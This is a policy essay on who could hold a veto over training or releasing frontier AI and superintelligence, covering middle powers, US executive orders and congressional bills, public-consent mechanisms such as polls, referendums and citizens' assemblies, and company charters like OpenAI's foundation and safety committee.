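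Being too weak to enforce a veto limits what middle powers can get, but it does not refute their claim to one, since weak countries can also have a right not to be put in danger. At present they could probably get companies that want their customers to meet some safety conditions, but they could not stop a determined American or Chinese government from training a model at home. Their position may soon get worse. Davidson warns that their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead, and a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence will care less about lost trade.

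Middle powers face a harder choice about what to ask for while they still have something to offer. Davidson believes that access would keep them strong, and that strong middle powers could, among other things, press for a slowdown. If he is right, a government can seek access now and still ask for a veto later. But access also creates dependence. A country that had rebuilt its economy around American models would find it very costly to join an embargo against the companies that supply them. A government that wants both access and a veto would do better to ask for them in the same negotiation, and to adopt the models only if it gets a say in later AI development.

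## National governments with the power to block training or release

Unlike middle powers, a host government has legal authority over the companies that build frontier AI. It can order a developer on its territory to stop, and can punish the developer for refusing. Most of the leading developers are American, so the laws with the most effect would come from Congress. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law.

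### Approval without a law

The US government already has some of this power in practice. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). This is a request, but OpenAI's experience suggests it is hard to refuse. The company had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues that this made government approval an established practice.

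OpenAI also had reason to cooperate because the government has other ways to hurt an AI company. In June, the administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, which led the company to suspend both for everyone. In September, the administration added to the informal system by announcing another executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

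This system has no published test that a model must pass. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many of its details are confidential. Critics have sued federal agencies, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes those agencies as disclosing very little about how they test models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or cleared it because it was safe.

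### The three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte had put forward in July.

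| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Department's regulator | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, in the July text |
| What the power covers | Release | Release, plus emergency halts and limits on the pace of development | Development, release and internal use, in the July text, if catastrophe is imminent |
| If nobody answers | The model stays unreleased | A model that meets federal standards can apparently go ahead | The developer carries on |
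| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |

MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did not respond, the model would stay blocked, unless the law set a deadline after which silence counted as consent. With such a deadline, an understaffed office would approve any model it failed to review in time. Licensing also depends on reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's own blueprint for federal regulation relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, and MONITOR's testers might face the same problem.

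Even with good tests, a licence to release a model comes after training and does not cover the developer's internal use of the model. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include computing power. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Because the draft has companies specify the bounds, the centre would need the power to reject any that were too generous.

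The July version of FRONTIER had the most explicit power over training. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes emergency orders that suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary would have to find in writing that the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", although a provisional order could rest on a preliminary judgement. According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would last up to 90 days and could be renewed. The Secretary could therefore stop a training run for about four and a half months, after which it could resume unless the order was renewed.

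A developer that ignored an order would face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. A violation that continued throughout a 90-day order could cost $900 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading model. A company that expected to build superintelligence might pay that, but its executives could also go to prison for up to ten years.

This power is meant for emergencies. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July bill as mainly a way to give the government more information about AI development, with "a big stick attached". The revised version still has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would not need to prove its model was safe before training it. Instead, the government would have to notice the danger and show that it was imminent. If AI speeds up its own development, that evidence might appear only shortly before the damage.

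### Who can overrule the regulator, and when the power would start

Each proposal gives the power to the Commerce Department, so a president who wanted a model released could replace a Secretary who refused to allow it. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Attorney General, another presidential appointee, would also have to be willing to enforce emergency orders in court.

A developer whose model was blocked would have strong reason to sue, and judges could overrule the refusal. Challenging a failure to refuse would be much harder. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If the Secretary declined to issue an emergency order, people who feared the model would probably have no remedy. They might have a better chance against a licence granted under MONITOR, since granting one is a decision to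 act, but they would still have to persuade a court that the model threatened them in particular.

States could provide another check, because all three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. A developer might then need to meet California's requirements as well as federal ones, and a state could still act if the Commerce Secretary did not. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on the development of frontier models, including any conditions on release, for three years, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators paired a power to block unsafe models with a similar override in September.

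Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors of the three bills will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The president could veto a new bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if the president signed it in early 2027, its limits on the pace of development would not apply until the second half of 2028, about a year after some people expect AI to be able to train its successor unaided.

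The regulator would also need staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new office's duties under the July bill, which included licensing the independent testers, reviewing safety incident reports, revising coverage thresholds and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. A Secretary without staff who understand the evidence would have to rely on the developer's account of it.

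### A ban, and a switch for emergencies

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 23 September would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Under the ban, regulators would not decide whether to allow superintelligence, so a company could not get a licence by lobbying or by promising to be careful.

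Somebody would still have to decide which projects the ban covered. Like MIRI's draft, a workable ban would need a limit that applies before training, perhaps on computing power or automated research. Whoever set that limit would hold much of the power that the ban was supposed to remove. Although the ban would be called permanent, a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law.

At the other extreme, a House bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would not restrict development until something went wrong. Companies would have to build a way to shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The companies that signed the Paris declaration promised similar mechanisms but kept control of them. A shutdown order is of little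 help if the model's weights have already spread.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading developer Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government be able to block risky training, including his own company's. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

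His plan covers decisions to start training and to use a model inside the company, which a licence for release would not cover. The waiting period would also apply without an official first having to find a danger. But it would only delay the next model, and the government would still have to decide how to use the extra time.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Established companies can gain even from strict rules if their competitors find them harder to meet. If assessments and audits cost each developer $50 million a year, for example, the expense would be minor for a company with billions in revenue, but a start-up with $100 million in funding would spend half of it in a year.

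This is a better argument against regulating small developers than against regulating the frontier, where a company must already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Congress could also exempt companies below a certain size or level of computing power. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, since it has the strongest model to use. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is some evidence that he is sincere, although a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a rule that outsiders can enforce.

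In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), it would have let the government block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. He argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now, and that passing it could forestall stronger laws. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

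Some critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, and others accuse it of wanting too little. Both groups could be right about its motives, since a company might want rules that burden its competitors and weak limits on itself. The remedy in either case is to keep companies from writing the standards. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signatories including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen call for the government, rather than companies, to set binding standards and require independent audits.

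Regulatory capture could still happen later, through the people who do the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations, which may hesitate to fail a company whose business they need. To address this, the July FRONTIER bill would have required Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the testers were independent of the AI industry. The bill's new office would also have charged large developers fees to cover some of its own costs. The SAFE AI draft uses government evaluators instead of commercial testers, but these evaluators answer to officials who may have their own interests.

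### An expert board over a government project

The risk of capture takes a different form if the government builds AGI itself. A 2025 paper on a centralised American AGI project proposes a law giving a board of experts the power to approve or refuse new training. This would put the veto at the most useful point, before a more capable model exists. If the law required the board's approval, training would also stop whenever the board could not agree.

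But the government would then be asking permission from a part of itself. The United States had a similar arrangement for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split up the agency in the 1970s, partly because of that conflict. An expert board would be more independent if its members had fixed terms and the president could not dismiss them for refusing to approve a training run. It would also need its own access to the project's test results. Without these protections, a president who believed that China was about to win would probably get the board's approval or replace the board.

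### Whom a national veto protects

A national veto would protect people in other countries only incidentally. If the Commerce Secretary stopped a model that might escape human control, people in Kenya and Japan would benefit as much as Americans. But people outside the United States could not ask for a refusal or appeal against an approval, and a regulator might reasonably read an American law as concerned with American lives. The regulator might also allow a model that threatened nobody in the United States but gave the American government a large military advantage over other countries. China's government could make the same choice about a Chinese model.

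A national veto therefore addresses loss of control better than it addresses domination by whoever leads in AI. It may even make domination more likely, because the government could block a model's public release and keep using the model itself. In MacAskill and Hadshar's simple model of dictatorship, the risk falls when more leaders have to agree. Giving the Commerce Secretary a veto doesn't increase the number who must agree if the president controls the Secretary. Companies would also be less able to refuse the president, since he could threaten to hold up their next model.

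The White House appears to want this kind of control. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were reporting informally to a White House office. This suggests that putting the regulator in a separate department would not be enough to keep the president out of its decisions, though it doesn't prove that anyone has changed a test result for political reasons.

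Defenders of a legal veto reply that anything weaker is only advice. The ARI letter says that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Schiff (2026) makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, where he wants the law to require independent monitors inside every AI developer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says she wants a system in which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". A board of scientists or a group of allies may have better judgement than the Commerce Secretary, but a developer can ignore them unless a government will enforce their decision.

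The defenders are right about enforcement, and the fear of executive power is a weaker argument against a law than it seems, because the executive already influences releases in private and without clear rules. A law could make that power harder to abuse than it is now by requiring written reasons, setting time limits and letting courts review refusals. A law that gave the president a broad new right to stop companies without any of these limits would be more dangerous.

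Congress could also use an enforceable national law to give foreigners a say. The law could forbid the Commerce Secretary to approve a training run above a certain size until an allied council had consented. An American court could then enforce the allies' refusal against an American company, which no foreign government can do by itself. MIRI's agreement would need something similar, since China's inspectors could refuse a run in Texas but could not arrest anyone for starting it. However, Congress could repeal the allies' right at any time unless the United States had also bound itself by treaty.

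## Public consent as a condition for building superintelligence

Some campaigners want the public itself, not just a regulator acting on its behalf, to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a Statement on Superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement calls for a prohibition until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

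Because the prohibition is the default, the public could stop superintelligence by not agreeing to it. Even if every expert thought a design was safe, the second condition, public buy-in, would still be unmet. But the Statement has no test for buy-in, so it is unclear which public must agree, by what majority, or who would announce the result. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could pick a favourable poll and declare the condition met. A developer could even cite the billion people who use its chatbot each month as evidence of buy-in, although using a chatbot does not imply consent to superintelligence.

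The signatories describe the public's role in different ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", a description that omits the public. Yoshua Bengio wanted the public to have "a much stronger say", which could mean anything from consultation to a veto.

FLI's later documents repeat the condition without explaining how to meet it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 people and 313 organisations, keeps the phrase "strong public buy-in" and adds that decisions about AI's role in transforming society "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". Under a strict reading, a president could not consent on the public's behalf, but the Declaration doesn't specify how the public would vote either.

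In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. FLI says more than 650 leaders and advocates attended the one-day meeting, but nobody had chosen them to represent the public. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that some speakers hoped to make AI an issue in the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, wanted executive action because he thought Congress would take too long (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). An executive order could slow AI development quickly, but the next president could cancel it just as quickly, without anyone else's approval. That same month, FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, listed what every country should do. His list included a halt to AI that improves itself, but no public vote.

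### Four ways to cast the veto

To turn public buy-in into a veto, a law would need to specify the question, who votes on it, the timetable, and how to count people who don't answer. The table gives one possible version of each of four methods, assuming that building superintelligence is already illegal.

| Method | Who votes | Question | How often | Does silence mean no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Every adult citizen | Should the ban end? | When the legislature calls a vote | Only if a set share of all eligible voters must approve |
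| Legislative vote | Elected members | Should this bill to lift the ban become law? | Whenever members bring a bill | Yes, unless the ban has an expiry date |
| Citizens' assembly | A few hundred people chosen by lot | Is the risk of this project acceptable? | Once for each project | Yes, if the project needs the assembly's approval |
| Standing poll | A new random sample each time | The same question in the same words | Every month or quarter | Only if "don't know" counts against approval |

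The United States has never held a national referendum, and its Constitution has no procedure for one. Congress could arrange an advisory vote but could then ignore the result. California lets voters pass state laws directly, and several leading developers have their headquarters there, but they could move their training runs to another state.

The outcome of a referendum can depend on whether support is measured as a share of votes cast or of all eligible voters. In Scotland's 1979 referendum on devolution, 51.6% of those who voted supported a Scottish assembly. The proposal still failed, because the law required the support of 40% of all registered voters and only about 33% had voted yes. If half of all eligible Americans had to approve superintelligence and turnout was 60%, the proposal would need about 83% of the votes cast.

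In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a process that would begin with a worldwide consultation run by AI chatbots. Within months, this could produce a draft of what people want AI to do and never to do. People would then test the draft in online discussions with one another. Finally, local and national assemblies would debate the main issues, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify or change the result.

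Under this plan, voters would settle general principles rather than approve or refuse a particular system. No court could enforce the principles. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which still has influence. She expects those who refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip deals, but a developer with enough chips and researchers could bear that loss.

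A **legislative vote** is the easiest method to arrange. The legislature bans superintelligence, and the ban stays until a later legislature repeals it, as it would under the bills that Sanders and others have proposed. But voters choose their representatives on many issues at once, so a senator who won on a promise to cut taxes could vote to lift the ban even if most people in the state wanted to keep it. A simple majority in Congress is also weak evidence of *strong* buy-in, and Congress can't pass an ordinary law that requires later Congresses to have a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban.

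**Citizens' assembly.** A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, whose members hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. Taiwan held one in 2024 on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-made fakes of real people. According to Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, then selected 447 people who together matched the population statistically. They talked at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter persuaded the other nine. AI helped run the discussions but was not used to promote any position. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. The assembly helped shape the policy but did not bind the legislature.

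AI companies have tried similar exercises but kept the final decision for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow, and trained a model on the answers. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Yet in January 2026 a small team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for its Claude models. The team used input from a few outside experts and the model itself, but did not consult the public.

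Governments have also disregarded citizens' assemblies. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but his government later weakened or rejected many of them. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because parliament followed it with a binding referendum in 2018, in which 66% of voters supported changing the constitution. An AI assembly could likewise study the evidence and then help write the question for a national vote.

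In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a worldwide assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to set the pace of development. They think the United States and China would each gain more from a shared slowdown than from a race, but each fears the other wouldn't slow down. Independent evaluators could check whether a company had slowed down. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators that the companies bring in and that apply the companies' own risk thresholds, so Landemore and Tang also want a witness that every side finds credible.

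Like MIRI's agreement, this plan depends on both governments preferring a shared slowdown to a race. Even a trusted assembly would need someone to enforce its refusals, and many designs for a global assembly don't provide for enforcement. One option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), for example, is an assembly chosen by lot that would publish reports to influence policy. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas come closer to a binding power in a piece published by Democracy Without Borders, where they suggest that a worldwide citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board.

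Campaigners often cite polls as evidence that the public has not agreed, but none of FLI's proposals makes a poll result the formal test of consent. Such a test would be cheap and quick, but repeated polls could end a ban by chance even if true support was below the threshold. Suppose the ban ended as soon as 60% of a sample supported lifting it, and the margin of error was 4.7 points. If true support was 58%, about one poll in five would reach 60% by chance, and monthly polls would have a 93% chance of reaching it at least once within a year.

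A refusal lasts only until the next poll, but nobody can undo consent once a superintelligence exists. Requiring four successive results above 60% would make a lucky pass very unlikely. Referendums have a similar problem if a government can keep calling them until it wins.

### What the polls have found

Recent American polls all show more caution than enthusiasm, but the size of the majority depends on the question. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published one poll with the Statement and a second, *New Poll* (2026), with the Declaration. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a third, conducted by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette.

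| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, published with the Statement | A national US sample | Waiting until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable | 64% in favour |
| FLI, 19–20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters, ±4.7 points | A prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, with strong public support | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
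| FLI, same poll | The same voters | A choice between two visions of AI's future | 80% chose human control, 10% chose speed |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |

The 80% result comes from the broadest question, which offered a choice between two visions. One combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and accountability for companies. The other had fast progress, few heavy rules and markets deciding what works. Someone who cared only about children's safety would probably have chosen the first, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

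The 69% result has a similar weakness, because the statement combined scientific consensus with public support. Voters who wanted to require only scientific consensus had no way to say so. Although the poll used nearly the same wording as the Declaration, it therefore doesn't measure how many Americans want the public to have a veto.

Campaigners can also change a result when they repeat it. FLI co-founder Max Tegmark said in the announcement of the Statement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure appears to come from the finding that only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. If so, the other 95% includes people who wanted modest rules and people who had no opinion.

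Bryson Gillette's question is closest to a vote on whether to go ahead now. Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Even counting undecided voters, a 58% majority was opposed, so strong buy-in was clearly missing, at least in the United States. Answers to a different kind of question point the same way. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about various visions of an AI future, and Silicon Valley's utopias did not appeal to them, according to *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026).

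Yet none of the questions in the table matches the one that voters would face under the Statement. Scientists would already have agreed that superintelligence could be safe, and voters would have to decide whether they wanted it. Some of the 69% might say yes, since their condition would have been met. Others might still object because they feared for their jobs or distrusted the companies. Asking people to imagine this situation would be more useful than polling them again about whether to wait.

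### Which public has to agree

All these polls sampled Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. When FLI released the first one, Aguirre said that AI developers had not asked humanity for permission, but that FLI had. A national poll cannot show that FLI asked humanity. If an American developer lost control of a superintelligence, people in Nigeria and Indonesia could die even though no one had asked for their consent.

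A global assembly would include people from around the world, but the leading states would find its composition hard to accept. If it had 1,000 members, allocated by population, about 40 would be American and about 170 Chinese. The US government already rejects international control of AI, and would be even less likely to let a body that was 96% foreign decide what American companies could build. Chinese members might also fear punishment for voting against a project their government supported, which would undermine the assembly's independence.

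*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) presents such an assembly as a counterweight to national competition. It describes one that organisers were already setting up, although it would start with climate change. An assembly might show that people in rival countries want similar limits on AI, which would help politicians who favour a treaty. Landemore expects some real disagreement, for instance with people in the West emphasising privacy and people in Africa and India more interested in economic development. She would publish results by region instead of averaging them.

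Governments can speak for their publics, as those that signed the Call for Control did, but many people live under governments they didn't elect. One compromise would be to require approval from both a national vote in the developer's country and a global assembly. Either American voters or the assembly could then block a project in the United States. The US government would enforce the national vote, and Congress could pass a law to enforce the assembly's refusal, as it could for a refusal by an allied council.

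### Could AI persuade people to consent?

Suppose a referendum campaign began with 58% opposed and 42% in favour. Supporters would need to gain just over eight points to win, and they could use AI to help. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. They also tested it against 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In text conversations, the canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, while AI moved them by 12.8.

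A campaign that relied on such conversations would need about 63% of voters to have one, assuming a gain of 12.8 points per conversation and, generously, that attitude changes turned into votes one for one. David Rand, whose research AIhub covers in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), considers it hard to get people to engage with a chatbot. It may be easier now that more than a billion people use AI, but most of them don't open a chatbot to argue about policy. Standard campaign advertisements reach people who haven't asked for them, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found them less persuasive than AI models in experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Opponents of superintelligence could use such models too, but the developers have a large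 stake in the vote and decide how the models respond to questions about it.

The default outcome also affects how much persuasion can achieve. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident. A campaign might therefore find it easier to make opponents doubt their views than to create firm supporters. Opponents who stay at home help the other side if the result depends only on votes cast, but staying at home has the same effect as voting no if superintelligence needs the approval of half of all eligible voters.

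AI could influence the process before the campaign starts. Political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures, as David Altman notes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). Landemore's consultation would go further and use the companies' own models to collect and summarise public opinion. She acknowledges the danger, citing an *Economist* investigation that found some models were more secular or individualist than any society in a survey of 88 countries. A citizens' assembly that met in person would be easier to protect, as long as neither the developers nor their models chose its evidence.

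### Can voters judge whether superintelligence is safe?

Few voters could assess a technical argument that a new AI system will stay under human control. Researchers disagree about how to test this, and some of the evidence may be too dangerous to publish. A referendum might therefore mainly measure which experts people trust. An assembly has more time to question experts, but whoever selects the witnesses can influence its verdict.

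The Statement partly avoids this problem by giving scientists and the public separate vetoes. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* supports a similar division of labour. Ordinary citizens are well placed to decide what a society values and how much risk it should accept. Specialists should diagnose technical failures, because that work is urgent and needs expert knowledge. Officials should handle emergencies within limits set in advance by an assembly, and an assembly should judge afterwards whether they acted properly.

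The main democratic reply is that whether to consent to a risk is not a technical question. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most diseases, the expected death toll would be about eight million, given a world population of about eight billion. Scientists can estimate the probability, but they cannot determine from their expertise whether the cures are worth the risk. Similarly, a surgeon knows far more than a patient about an operation but still needs the patient's consent.

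*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Some in the industry concede part of this. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted "no one" elected him, but presents him as opposed to letting voters decide AI's future. Amodei has also called for "democratic coordination" on safety limits, as Landemore and Tang note, so he may object more to direct votes than to democratic control.

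The comparison with surgery is limited because a patient accepts a risk only for himself. If 60% of voters approved a superintelligence, the other 40% would face the same danger without having agreed to it, and so would children and future generations. Requiring every person's consent would make approval impossible. A high threshold is the obvious compromise and probably the best reason for the word "strong" in the Statement. It would leave fewer people exposed to a danger they had voted against, though a minority that badly wanted the cures could object that others had denied them a chance to live.

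## Company charters that give a public-interest body the last word

A developer can write a veto into its own charter, without governments or voters imposing one from outside. The charter gives a body with no stake in the company's profits the power to overrule people who have a stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have both created such a body. Each body's main power is to choose the company's directors, which is a slower and less certain way to stop a training run than a right to veto the run directly.

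### How a charter can entrench a purpose

An ordinary company's shareholders elect its directors, who are expected to serve the shareholders' interests. Directors have more freedom in a public benefit corporation, the legal form that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Delaware law requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

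This freedom doesn't give the public a veto. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person in Kenya whom a model might harm has no standing. The form is also easy to abandon. Since 2020, Delaware has let a simple majority of the votes turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary one, unless its charter sets a higher bar.

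A special class of shares offers stronger protection. If a charter gives one class a right, such as electing most of the directors, Delaware law generally requires that class's consent to remove it. If the class has only one share, its holder can veto that removal. A company may still be able to escape the rule by merging into a new company with a different charter, unless the rule also covers mergers.

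The holder of the special shares can be a foundation, which has no owners to pay. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its capital and 77% of its votes. In October 2025 it disagreed with the company's board over how to renew the board's membership, and most of the directors left within weeks. A foundation can therefore change a company's leadership quickly, but only if the foundation's own board chooses to, and that board can change its mind.

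The last method is to require consent from someone outside the company, such as a public official. OpenAI's charter comes closest to this, because OpenAI began as a charity and had to satisfy two state attorneys general before it could restructure.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its profit-making subsidiary. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. The board reinstated Altman within days, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't have kept the company running afterwards.

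In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It reversed that decision in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued to stop the change, but in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while his case continued. The attorneys general had more influence because OpenAI needed them not to object.

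OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation controls the company because it alone appoints the directors, and it can remove them. Investors can't gain the right to appoint directors by buying more shares.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how the company develops and releases its models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and its strongest stated power is to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. This is closer to a true veto than the power to replace directors, because the committee can block one model without dismissing anyone.

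However, halting a release comes late in a model's development, and the restructuring terms do not expressly let the committee forbid a training run. The committee could demand safeguards during development. The company might then have to stop training until they were in place, but it could argue that it was free to continue while it worked on them. It is also unclear whether "release" covers use inside the company, a gap that a government licence for release would also leave.

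The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out conditions in a statement that she would not object to the restructuring:

- The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.
- The safety committee must belong to the foundation, and its chair may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on the board.
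- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a separate agreement with similar protections and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

If OpenAI proposed to weaken its safety committee, Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, would get advance notice and could sue, but OpenAI wouldn't need her consent. She is also elected by Delaware voters and has no staff of AI researchers. She could probably tell whether OpenAI had abolished the committee, but it would be much harder for her to tell whether the committee had been too lenient about a particular model.

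The third condition addresses a more basic weakness, the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. If two of the eight sat only on the foundation's board, the other six would still be supervising themselves.

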